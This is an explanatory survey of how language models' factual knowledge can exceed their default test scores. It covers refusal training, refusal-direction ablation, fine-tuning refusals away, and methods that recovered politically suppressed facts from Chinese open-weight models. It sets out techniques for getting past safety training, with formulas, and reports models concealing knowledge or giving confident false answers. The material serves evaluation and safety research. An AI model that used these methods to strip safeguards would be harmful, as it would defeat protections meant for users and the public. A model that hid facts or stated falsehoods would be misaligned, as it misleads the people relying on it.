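# Cases where language models knew far more than their default test scores showed

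## What a default knowledge score measures and why little headroom is expected

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. Developers and researchers routinely test these models' factual knowledge by asking them a set of questions and comparing their answers with a key. A model's default score is the share of questions the released version answers correctly when asked in the ordinary way, without elicitation. Elicitation is any effort to get the model to show what it can do, from better prompts to further training.

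Elicitation usually adds little to a model's score on factual questions. The known exceptions, some of them very large, involve models that refuse to answer, conceal politically sensitive facts, or reproduce a fact in one wording or language but miss it in another. Judging these cases requires some understanding of how a model arrives at an answer and how a tester scores it.

### From question to score

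Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation. Suppose a model is given the unfinished sentence "The World Health Organization was founded in" and assigns a probability of 0.55 to "1948" (the right year), 0.20 to "1946", and the remaining 0.25 to everything else. These numbers are invented, and the example treats each year as a single token.

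Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this model would write 1948 on every run. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so 1948 would appear in about 55 of 100 runs. The sampler's temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the sampler uses the model's own distribution, and towards 0 it approaches greedy decoding, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the odds of 1948 over 1946 from 2.75:1 to about 7.6:1. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reports, in agreement with earlier work, that temperatures between 0 and 1 have no significant effect on accuracy in multiple-choice tests.

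A tester can also skip the writing and read the probabilities directly. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the standard recipe. The log-probability of a candidate answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it:

log P(answer | question) = log p(token 1 | question) + log p(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

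Forced choice scores each option of a multiple-choice question by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's answer, even if the model would have declined to answer when writing freely. Each extra token usually adds another negative number, which favours short options, so many testers divide the sum by the option's length. Some testers use cloze scoring, which scores the full wording of each option. Others use lettered scoring, which lists the options in the prompt and compares only the probabilities of their letters.

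On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing yields 25% on average. A model that knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest would score k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing a fifth of the facts. On questions with free-form answers, guessing yields close to zero.

A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the long first stage in which developers adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next token across a vast collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant. Anyone with access to the weights can fine-tune it further.

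Safety training also comes after pretraining. It teaches a model to decline or redirect certain requests but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) explain that specially crafted prompts can get around safety training, and that this is one motive for unlearning, the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model.

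### Why extra effort should add little

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model multiply two six-digit numbers, because each step is easier than the whole problem. Recalling the year the World Health Organization was founded involves no such steps, and it requires no plan or tool. Training either stored the year in the model's weights or did not. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the observation that a question about a single fact does not need to be broken into steps, so it is hard to see what reasoning would contribute.

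The older evidence concerns chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers, using the same model and data in each comparison. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories combined, accuracy was 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting.

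Their own runs, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed a somewhat larger gain on knowledge tests, from 73.3% to 77.5%. Mathematics scores rose from 22.6% to 50.2%. Much of the knowledge gain probably came from calculation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. The literature survey is weaker evidence here because its encyclopedic questions usually came with a text to consult, so they tested recall only in part.

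Other changes to prompt wording have done no better. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that step-by-step prompts produced modest average gains in ordinary models and marginal gains in models that already reason before answering. According to Wharton research reported by Penn Today, telling six models to act as experts did not consistently improve their performance on graduate-level questions.

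A newer measurement comes closer to pure recall. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions without access to search. They varied the amount of thinking, which is the text a model generates before its final answer. For most models, more thinking brought no consistent gain. OpenAI's o4-mini produced over eight times as many thinking tokens at higher settings, but its accuracy barely changed. Taking a majority vote over as many as 15 sampled answers also helped little. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash improved steadily, gaining about 4 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On a separate set of very hard questions, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it had a search tool, but did not improve it without one.

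Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation from information theory. Suppose the right answer is one of m equally likely candidates and nothing in the question narrows them down. Whatever a fixed model writes, and however often one samples it, the text depends on the true answer only by way of the weights. The final answer therefore cannot carry more information about the truth than the weights do. Fano's inequality turns this ceiling into an error rate:

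P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

Here I is the amount of information the model contains about the answer. With 1,000 candidate answers and I = 0, at least 90% of the model's answers will be wrong, however long it thinks.

The bound limits a model's score only where its weights hold little. Where they hold the answer and the model fails to use it, extra computation can help, as Zhao and colleagues found. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 scored 20.1% with minimal thinking and 41.4% with a modest amount. The prompt invited the model to say "I don't know", which it did on about 55% of questions with minimal thinking and 44% with more, so some of the rise may reflect a greater readiness to answer. But wrong answers also fell, from 24.5% to 14.9%, which readiness alone would not explain. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.9 points from thinking, and Qwen3-8B gained nothing. Gekhman and colleagues also found that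 thinking helps models recall single facts. The expectation of little headroom is therefore safest for a model that already thinks a little before it answers. It is much safer for rewording, resampling and still longer thinking than for the step from no thinking to some.

### Headroom and the recovery fraction

Headroom is the score after strong elicitation minus the default score. In an invented example, a model answers 62% of a set of history questions correctly by default and 65% after testers have tried many prompts, longer thinking and repeated sampling. Its headroom is 3 points, and a small gain like this is typical. A second invented model scores 8% on a medical test because it declines most questions, then 70% once it stops declining. Its headroom is 62 points, but luck may account for part of that. A model that knows nothing can go from 0% to about 25% on a four-option test by guessing,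 so headroom should be reported alongside the chance level.

The recovery fraction applies where someone has pushed a score down, and gives the share of the loss that comes back:

recovery fraction = (recovered − suppressed) / (original − suppressed)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model scored 65% originally, 29% after suppression and 56% after an attempt at recovery. The attempt recovered 27 of the 36 lost points, a fraction of 0.75. This fraction is unreliable when the original loss is small. If suppression had lowered the score only from 65% to 61%, a random increase of 2 points would count as recovering half the loss.

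Not all published figures follow this formula. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" divides the suppressed model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining, and subtracts nothing. If the suppressed model stayed at 25% after retraining and the original scored 65%, the recovery rate would be 38% even though nothing had been recovered.

### Four reasons for a wrong or missing answer

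A low default score can mean that the model never stored the fact, perhaps because the training text lacked it or mentioned it too rarely. It can also mean that the model stored the fact but fails to recall it. Such a model can complete a passage like the one it learned from and still miss a question worded differently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, although missing facts call for more pretraining and failed recall calls for better use of what the model already holds.

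Sometimes a model withholds an answer it could give. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed the subject completely when judged by its written answers. Forced-choice scoring doesn't count the refusals and gives a very different result.

Forced choice can still distort a score, because the tester can also score an answer wrongly. Across MMLU, the same model's most probable answer letter differed from its written answer on 51.4% of questions. Its accuracy was 41.0% when scored by written answer and 34.9% when scored by letter.

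Format alone can change a score more than most elicitation does. On the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured Mistral-7B at 50.1% with cloze scoring and 72.4% with lettered scoring. Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports a finding that reversed with the scoring rule. On the same 2,000 questions, storing a small model's weights at lower precision appeared to raise its accuracy by 9.8 points under one version of cloze scoring and to lower it by 13.6 points under lettered scoring.

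Refusals are also easy to miscount. Abbas and colleagues' first keyword list caught a third of the refusals that human annotators identified. It caught 60% when they excluded responses they had included because of known detection failures. All their models had fewer than two billion parameters, and larger models may be less affected by such problems.

### Revealed or taught

Elicitation can help when the problem is recall, withholding or scoring, but it cannot draw out a fact that the model never stored. If the score on such a fact rises anyway, the method has supplied the answer or improved the guessing. Any claim of hidden knowledge must therefore show that the method revealed knowledge already in the weights rather than teaching it. This is hard to show with fine-tuning, because training a model on a thousand biology questions may raise its biology score for either reason, or for both.

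One safeguard is to train on facts that carry no information about the test facts. Deeb and Roger do this by randomly dividing a set of facts, training the model on 628 of them and testing it on another 157. The facts have to be independent, so that someone who knew all but one could not work out the last. They include the years of 20th-century events and randomly generated birthdays for randomly generated names. If training on some of these birthdays raises the score on others, the training data cannot have supplied the answers, so the training must have undone whatever kept the model from giving them.

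Real exam questions overlap, so training a model on some of them may teach it the answers to others. Researchers can check for this by giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. When Deeb and Roger did this with the random birthdays, the highest accuracy they could reach on four-option questions was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Similar training raised accuracy from 35% to 83% in a model that had learned such birthdays and then learned to hide them.

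Prompting, sampling, thinking and forced choice avoid most of the problem because they don't change the weights. Given the information-theoretic ceiling, if a model with unchanged weights has no outside source, a score well above chance on facts that nobody could guess must draw on what the weights already contain. The prompt itself can still reveal part of an answer, for instance through worked examples. A thinking model may also infer a fact from other facts it holds, so Calderon and colleagues switch thinking off when they test whether a model has stored something.

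A failed attempt to recover knowledge is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the knowledge may be gone or the method may have been too weak to reach it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their own method has this limit. If each fact were hidden in a separate part of a model's network, training on some facts might not bring back the others, even though the weights still held them.

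## Answers withheld by refusal training

Most factual tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so safety training can lower a model's score without removing any of its knowledge. If the refusals stop, the score may rise by tens of points. But only correct answers are evidence of knowledge, since a model that no longer refuses may still evade the question or answer incorrectly.

### How refusals lower a score

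Take an invented model that knows the answers to 70% of the questions in a test and refuses 60% of the questions at random. It attempts the other 40% and gets 70% of those right, so its default score is

0.40 × 0.70 = 28%

If it answered everything, it would score 70%. The headroom is 42 points, and refusals account for all of it.

In practice, both refusals and knowledge depend on the topic. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 test questions but refuses 60 of the 100. It scores 40% if the refusals include all 30 questions it cannot answer, and 10% if it refuses only questions it can answer. Scoring only the 40 questions it attempts does not solve the problem, because it would then score 100% in the first case and 25% in the second.

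*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed an extreme version of this gap with school arithmetic. The researchers reworded word problems to be about bombs and other harmful things, then reworded them again to be about unicorns and magic potions. They kept a problem only if Claude 3.5 Haiku solved the harmless version. The model refused 92.8% of the harmful versions, so it could have scored at most 7.2% on problems it was able to solve.

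Forced choice ignores refusals, so it can avoid part of this loss. On a four-option test, the invented model would score 77.5% this way, from the 70% of answers it knows plus a quarter of the remaining 30% by luck.

Comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters does not help with open questions, which have no list of options. Refusal training also changes these probabilities. When a model is about to refuse, most of the probability goes to the opening words of the refusal, and the tester has to compare the small amounts left on the letters. The most probable letter may not be the answer the model would have given if it were not refusing.

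Some evidence suggests that these leftover probabilities are informative. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, put questions from two large opinion surveys to 26 models and compared the results with public opinion in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Scores ranged from 0, as far from the national average as the answer scale allowed, to 1, an exact match. On 29 sensitive questions, the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690 on average. When models refused, their leftover probabilities scored 0.718.

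The gap is small, and the questions are about values, so they don't have correct answers in the way factual questions do. The gap also disappeared, on average, when Zahraei and colleagues expanded the set to 222 questions. Relabelling the options changed the readings for single questions, so they rely only on averages. Even so, the result suggests that models often have a reasonable answer that they decline to give.

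OLMo-32B's training history supports the same conclusion. Over three successive stages of training, its refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then 35.7%, with no sign that the answers it still gave had become worse. The score of those answers went from 0.599 to 0.670 and then 0.667.

### The refusal direction

A tester with access to a model's weights can also try to switch refusal off. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each model, refusal depended largely on one direction in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. At each layer, every token has its own list of thousands of activations. The list works like the coordinates of a point, and a direction is a line along which points can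 differ.

To estimate the direction, the researchers recorded a model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

Averaging cancels much of what is particular to a single instruction, such as its subject, and keeps what consistently separates the two groups. Ablation then removes the part of every activation x that lies along r. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, the new activation is

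x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The product r̂ · x is the projection of x, or how far x extends along the direction. The subtraction reduces this to zero and leaves the part of x at right angles to the direction unchanged. Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 5) has a projection of 7, and ablation turns it into (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of 0.

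Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from a public test set. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. With the direction removed, the models refused much less often and produced unsafe content. The researchers measured refusals and unsafe content separately, because a reply without an apology can still be incoherent or harmless. They detected refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and used a classifier to detect unsafe content.

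In the reverse experiment, adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list yoga's health benefits on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Neither measure shows whether an answer is correct, since an unsafe answer can be full of errors. Zahraei and colleagues came a little closer to testing the content. They moved the refusal rate anywhere between 0% and 100% by strengthening or weakening a refusal direction. When they removed the direction, the model wrote the answer that its forced-choice probabilities had already favoured while it was refusing, though these were again survey questions.

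### From not refusing to answering

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) confirms that a small edit can remove refusal from some models but not all. Reblitz-Richardson used a rank-one edit, which builds the subtraction into the model's weights. Before and after the edit, he measured refusals on harmful requests and accuracy on 48 multiple-choice questions about moral judgment.

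| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Moral-judgment accuracy before | Moral-judgment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60% |

Refusals vanished in OLMo and Qwen but fell by only about half in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson edited less of the network than Arditi and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference.

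A model can also stop refusing without answering. In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo's refusal direction at only one point in the network. Of 100 harmful requests, OLMo stopped refusing 17, but all 17 replies opened with apparent agreement and then steered the user elsewhere. It also started refusing 33 requests that it had not refused before.

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) describes another way models can avoid answering, which is to leave the conversation. The researchers gave models the option to leave and tested three versions of Qwen3-8B with refusal removed. These versions refused less often than the original, but on some measures they were substantially more likely to leave without refusing.

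*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases of several open model families and found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove. After removal, 16.8% of responses in the main comparison were neither refusals nor, according to one classifier, the harmful content the prompts asked for. That classifier labeled 75.1% of the non-refusals harmful. A second classifier, reading the same responses, labeled 55.8% of them harmful, which would mean that roughly 30% of all responses were neither refusals nor harmful. Many responses also reached the length limit, which may have cut some off before they answered the prompt.

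Nikolić and colleagues separate non-refusal from correctness by using questions with known answers. They first measure how often a model gives any answer, then how often those answers are correct. They compare the second figure with the accuracy of the original model, and call the relative loss the jailbreak tax (a jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its refusals):

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when answering) / original accuracy

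Suppose the invented model answers 95% of questions after its refusals are removed, and gets 56% of those answers right. Its original accuracy was 70%, so the tax is (70 − 56) / 70, or 20%. Its score on the whole test is 0.95 × 0.56, or about 53%. A tester who counted only refusals would report a 95% success rate and miss the lost accuracy.

### Why ablation can understate knowledge

Ablation changes a model's activations on every question, including those it would never refuse. In the two-dimensional example, the harmless average of (1, 1) also has a component of 1.4 units along the refusal direction, which ablation removes. If the network uses that component for anything besides refusal, its other answers may get worse.

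Ablating the refusal direction can leave a model's accuracy on ordinary factual questions almost unchanged. Arditi and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, before and after ablation. In the largest model of each of the five families they studied, the score changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. Their software scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, so refusals could not have lowered the original scores. The result therefore shows that ablation did little harm to the models' knowledge, but not that it made withheld knowledge available.

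The same five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The researchers point out that its questions include conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects models refuse to discuss.

Ablation seems to do more damage to models that think before answering. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ablated four such models and tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks. Scores fell in 10 of 12 comparisons, typically by 5 to 30% in relative terms. The tasks were benign, so these losses reflect damage to the models' abilities.

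If the invented model suffered losses of that size, its score after ablation would be between 49% and 66.5%, even with every refusal gone. The recovery fraction would be between 0.50 and 0.92, and a tester who relied on the new score would underestimate the model's knowledge by 3.5 to 21 points. These figures may exaggerate the problem for factual recall, because a damaged model has far more chances to go wrong in a long chain of reasoning than in recalling a single fact.

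Yamaguchi and colleagues found that one version of ablation raised GPT-OSS-20B's share of unfinished outputs from 2.4% to 39.9%. Some of the model's thinking looped or turned into gibberish. A tester who checked only for refusals could count such outputs as successes.

Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's moral-judgment accuracy from 75% to 60%, a loss of seven of the 48 scenarios. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75%, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction. At half strength, the edit lowered accuracy by 8 points, while Llama still refused 90% of harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that Llama's refusals draw on much of the same moral content as its judgments, whereas OLMo's depend mainly on a narrower signal of harm.

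After the full edit, a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations) still detected moral content in Llama without error. Some of the relevant information had therefore survived, even though the answers had become worse. But detecting moral content is easier than judging a scenario, so the model may still have lost some of what it needed for those judgments.

### Fine-tuning refusals away

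A tester can also fine-tune a model on questions paired with real answers until it answers instead of refusing. In principle, this has two advantages over ablation. It does not require refusal to lie along a single direction, and it rewards good answers, so it can preserve or restore abilities that a cruder edit would damage.

Fine-tuning a model to answer may also teach it facts, so the tester needs training facts that reveal nothing about the test facts, as in Deeb and Roger's design. Ablation uses no answers, only the average difference between two groups of prompts, and that difference cannot supply the date of a treaty or the name of an enzyme. The risk of teaching the model facts matters to developers who test for dangerous capabilities with refusals removed.

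Arditi and colleagues note that fine-tuning away safety guardrails also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA in a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues. Since ablation had the same effect, some of the loss may come from removing the model's caution, whichever method is used.

Nikolić and colleagues designed an experiment in which the original accuracy is known. They trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or mathematics questions, then tried to undo the refusals with several methods, including fine-tuning. The biology test consisted of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public proxy test for hazardous knowledge. The models had answered these questions before the refusal training, so any remaining drop in accuracy had to come from that training or from the attempt to undo it.

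Every method got past the refusals. The best recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, so the refusal training had destroyed little of the models' ability. The worst reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, which would take a model from solving 90% of the problems to solving about 7%. Methods that substantially rewrote the request did the most damage, and a tester who tried only one of those might conclude that the model could barely do arithmetic.

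These refusals had been added recently and covered narrow subjects. A developer's own safety training is broader, and the results for Llama suggest it may be harder to separate from the rest of what a model has learned.

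## Political facts that Chinese open-weight models conceal

Several Chinese language models sometimes refuse to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Falun Gong and Xinjiang, and sometimes give confident false answers. A tester who sees a refusal knows that the score may understate the model's knowledge, but a confident false answer looks the same as ignorance. Because the developers publish the models' weights, outside researchers can test what else the models can produce on these subjects.

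Chinese regulation gives developers a reason to train models this way. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) describe rules issued in 2023 that forbid content inciting subversion or harming the nation's image, and that require many services to undergo a security assessment before launch. They asked nine models 145 political questions, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five non-Chinese models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models.

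Some of the inaccurate responses disputed the question, some left out the main point, and others were made up. For example, one model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

That answer alone doesn't show concealment, because the model may never have learned who Liu was. Decades of censorship have kept some subjects largely out of Chinese online text. Pan and Xu doubt that gaps in training data explain everything, because refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English prompts than between Chinese and non-Chinese models. But that comparison covers only refusals, and missing knowledge explains an invented answer more plausibly than a refusal. A tester needs to get the true answer from the same model to distinguish concealment from ignorance.

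### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tried to obtain such answers. Researchers usually test elicitation methods on models they have trained to hide something. Behaviour added this way can be narrow and easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method being tested. The Chinese developers suppressed political facts for their own reasons, so the researchers could not have shaped the suppression to suit their methods. The facts are also public, so anyone can check the grading.

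GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, each question five times. GPT-4.1 rated the responses from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with refusals scored at 50. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

This selection favoured questions that Qwen answered falsely, since a question it always refused would have averaged 50 and ranked behind them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often these models refuse political questions in general. Casademunt and colleagues expect that removing the refusal direction would have largely solved a test of questions the models always refuse.

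The researchers took the reference facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that answers these questions accurately and has roughly the same general ability as the two smaller Qwen models in the study. It answered each question 20 times, and GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims. The researchers merged duplicates, had Gemini 3 Flash check each claim, and dropped any claim that appeared in fewer than three of the 20 answers. This left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008, they include that he helped draft Charter 08, a call for democratic freedoms, and that it drew on Czechoslovakia's Charter 77.

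Each tested model then answered every question 10 times. Gemini 3 Flash marked each response as a refusal or an answer, and marked each reference fact as stated, contradicted or not mentioned. The researchers reported results for single responses and for all 10 combined. In the combined results, a fact counts as stated if more responses state it than contradict it.

### Falsehoods, omissions and refusals

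The table shows the default results as percentages. The first three columns of figures describe single responses, and the last three describe the pooled facts.

| Model | Refusals | Responses with a falsehood | Facts stated | Pooled: stated | Pooled: contradicted | Pooled: never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 6.4 | 36.6 | 44.9 | 68.8 | 22.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.6 | 45.4 | 14.1 | 26.5 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
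| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.1 | 37.6 | 14.8 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 49.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6 | 43.9 | 24.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.0 | 43.8 | 25.4 | 39.5 | 32.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0 | 3.9 | 82.0 | 97.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

All five Chinese models contradicted a reference fact at least twice as often as they refused. DeepSeek-R1 mostly omitted facts, while the small Qwen3-VL-8B contradicted more facts than it omitted.

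Asking Qwen3-32B each question ten times raised the share of reference facts it stated by 24 points, far more than resampling usually adds on factual questions. A single response rarely covers every reference fact, so part of that gain is unrelated to censorship. GPT-4.1-mini gained 16 points when asked ten times.

### Which methods recovered the facts

Some of the methods change only the text the model receives. The researchers tried a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for honest or neutral answers. They also wrote the first words of the model's answer, rephrasing the question as the start of a statement. In few-shot prompting, they began the conversation with 16 unrelated factual questions and the model's own correct answers.

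Plain-text continuation leaves out the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The model continues a document in which a censored Chinese AI has dodged the question and an unbiased AI is about to answer it.

Steering adds a direction associated with truthfulness to the model's activations while it writes. The other two methods change the model's weights instead. One removes the refusal direction, then uses light fine-tuning to repair the damage. The other, honesty fine-tuning, trains the model on honest answers about unrelated topics. The table gives the pooled percentages for the two smaller Qwen models.

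| Method | Changes weights? | Qwen3-32B: stated | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: stated | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| System prompt | No | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Starting the answer | No | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Few-shot prompting | No | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Plain-text continuation | No | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
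| Steering | No | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Refusal direction removed | Yes | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | Yes | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |

On Qwen3-32B, four quite different methods scored within about a point of each other. On the smaller model, honesty fine-tuning did much better than the other methods, but the model still contradicted a fifth of the facts. In another method, the researchers wrote the start of the user's next message and let the model continue it. With this method, both models stated a smaller share of the facts than they did by default.

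A model can still make false statements after its refusals are removed. Removing the refusal direction from Qwen3-VL-8B cut refusals from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of responses containing a falsehood rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. In Qwen3-32B, the same change reduced that share from 36.6% to 23.4%.

The two strongest prompting methods, few-shot prompting and plain-text continuation, raised the share of facts that all three larger models stated. DeepSeek-R1's share rose 66 points, from 26.1% to 92.0%, with few-shot prompting, and to 86.7% with continuation. MiniMax-M2.5 rose from 41.3% to 87.4% with few-shot prompting and 91.7% with continuation, and Qwen3.5-397B from 39.5% to 67.2% and 80.5%. With continuation, the models still contradicted between 2.0% and 7.2% of facts. With few-shot prompting, DeepSeek-R1 contradicted 3.6%, MiniMax-M2.5 6.5% and Qwen3.5-397B 20.1%.

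Some of these methods seem to work by disrupting the suppression rather than by encouraging honesty. Filling the conversation with random chat also made Qwen3-32B noticeably more truthful, and so did fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers.

### Known, guessed or taught

Casademunt and colleagues treat occasional truthful answers as evidence of suppressed knowledge because the facts in them must come from the model's weights. If Qwen gives the official account in nine responses and connects Charter 08 with Charter 77 in the tenth, neither the question nor the random sampling of tokens could have supplied that connection.

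That evidence is weaker when the fact is easy to guess. A model that picked a year at random from 20 candidates would have a 40% chance of naming the right one at least once in ten responses. The pooling rule guards against this, because the wrong years would outnumber the right one and the fact would count as contradicted. The rule is less effective when a model could easily guess the fact from the question, such as the fact that videos of a 2019 incident in the Hong Kong metro circulated widely on social media.

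Plain-text continuation makes guessing even easier because the document describes the first answer as party-approved, which hints at the direction a better answer should take. Few-shot prompting gives no such hint and recovered even more from DeepSeek-R1, so the hint cannot explain most of that model's gain.

The training set chosen for honesty fine-tuning has nothing to do with Chinese politics, so it is unlikely to have taught the model the facts. In one example, a language coach refuses to help a student game an English exam, and the model assesses whether the refusal was honest. Qwen3-32B wrote the training answers itself, so they could not have passed on facts from a Western model.

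The case is less clear for Alpaca. Its original answers improved truthfulness, but answers rewritten by a DeepSeek model did not. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the originals may have led the models to adopt non-Chinese values. Adopting those values could change which account a model gives, but it would not teach the model the details of a particular event.

The reference facts are biased because they came from GPT-4.1-mini. That model's 97.8% score is close to circular, and a Chinese model can lose points by stressing other true facts. Gemini 3 Flash both checked the facts and graded the answers, so it could repeat a fact-checking mistake when grading.

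The recovery fraction also requires a score from before the suppression, which is not available for these models. With 97.8% as a rough substitute, the fraction is 0.92 for DeepSeek-R1 under few-shot prompting and 0.65 for Qwen3-VL-8B after honesty fine-tuning. Facts missing from the training data can explain little of DeepSeek-R1's low default score, since the model stated 92% of the facts under few-shot prompting. Missing facts could explain more of Qwen3-VL-8B's remaining shortfall, but so could suppression that the fine-tuning failed to undo.

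The researchers also tested whether each Qwen model could judge answers without having to state the facts itself. They showed the model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. Averaged over truthful and untruthful answers, Qwen3-32B was right 86.3% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 83.2%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 91.8% and 96.3% respectively on the same answers. Recognising an evasive answer is easier than recalling the missing fact, so these results support the claim that the models have hidden knowledge but don't prove that they know any particular fact.

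*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for saying that a model believes something. One of its criteria is that the model states the claim with high probability once the pressure to say otherwise is gone. An occasional truthful answer doesn't meet this criterion, but DeepSeek-R1's few-shot results come much closer.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reused the 90 questions with newer Chinese models and trained probes on a large collection of other falsehoods. In all but the smallest model, the probes gave a false political answer a higher score than a truthful one in at least 98% of random pairs. The researchers kept only answers that a judge model had rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful, which made the task easier. The probes may also have responded partly to the style of official statements.

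### When the answer drops what the thinking contained

When a model thinks before answering, researchers can also look for suppressed facts by comparing its thinking with its final answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, did this with DeepSeek-R1, asking it in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. As a control, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the Suez Canal blockage.

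Only 12 sensitive topics produced an error message or a blank reply. For all the others, the thinking contained at least one keyword from the prompt, but for 72 topics, or 11.1% of the 646, the final answer contained none of the prompt's keywords. This never happened with the comparison topics.

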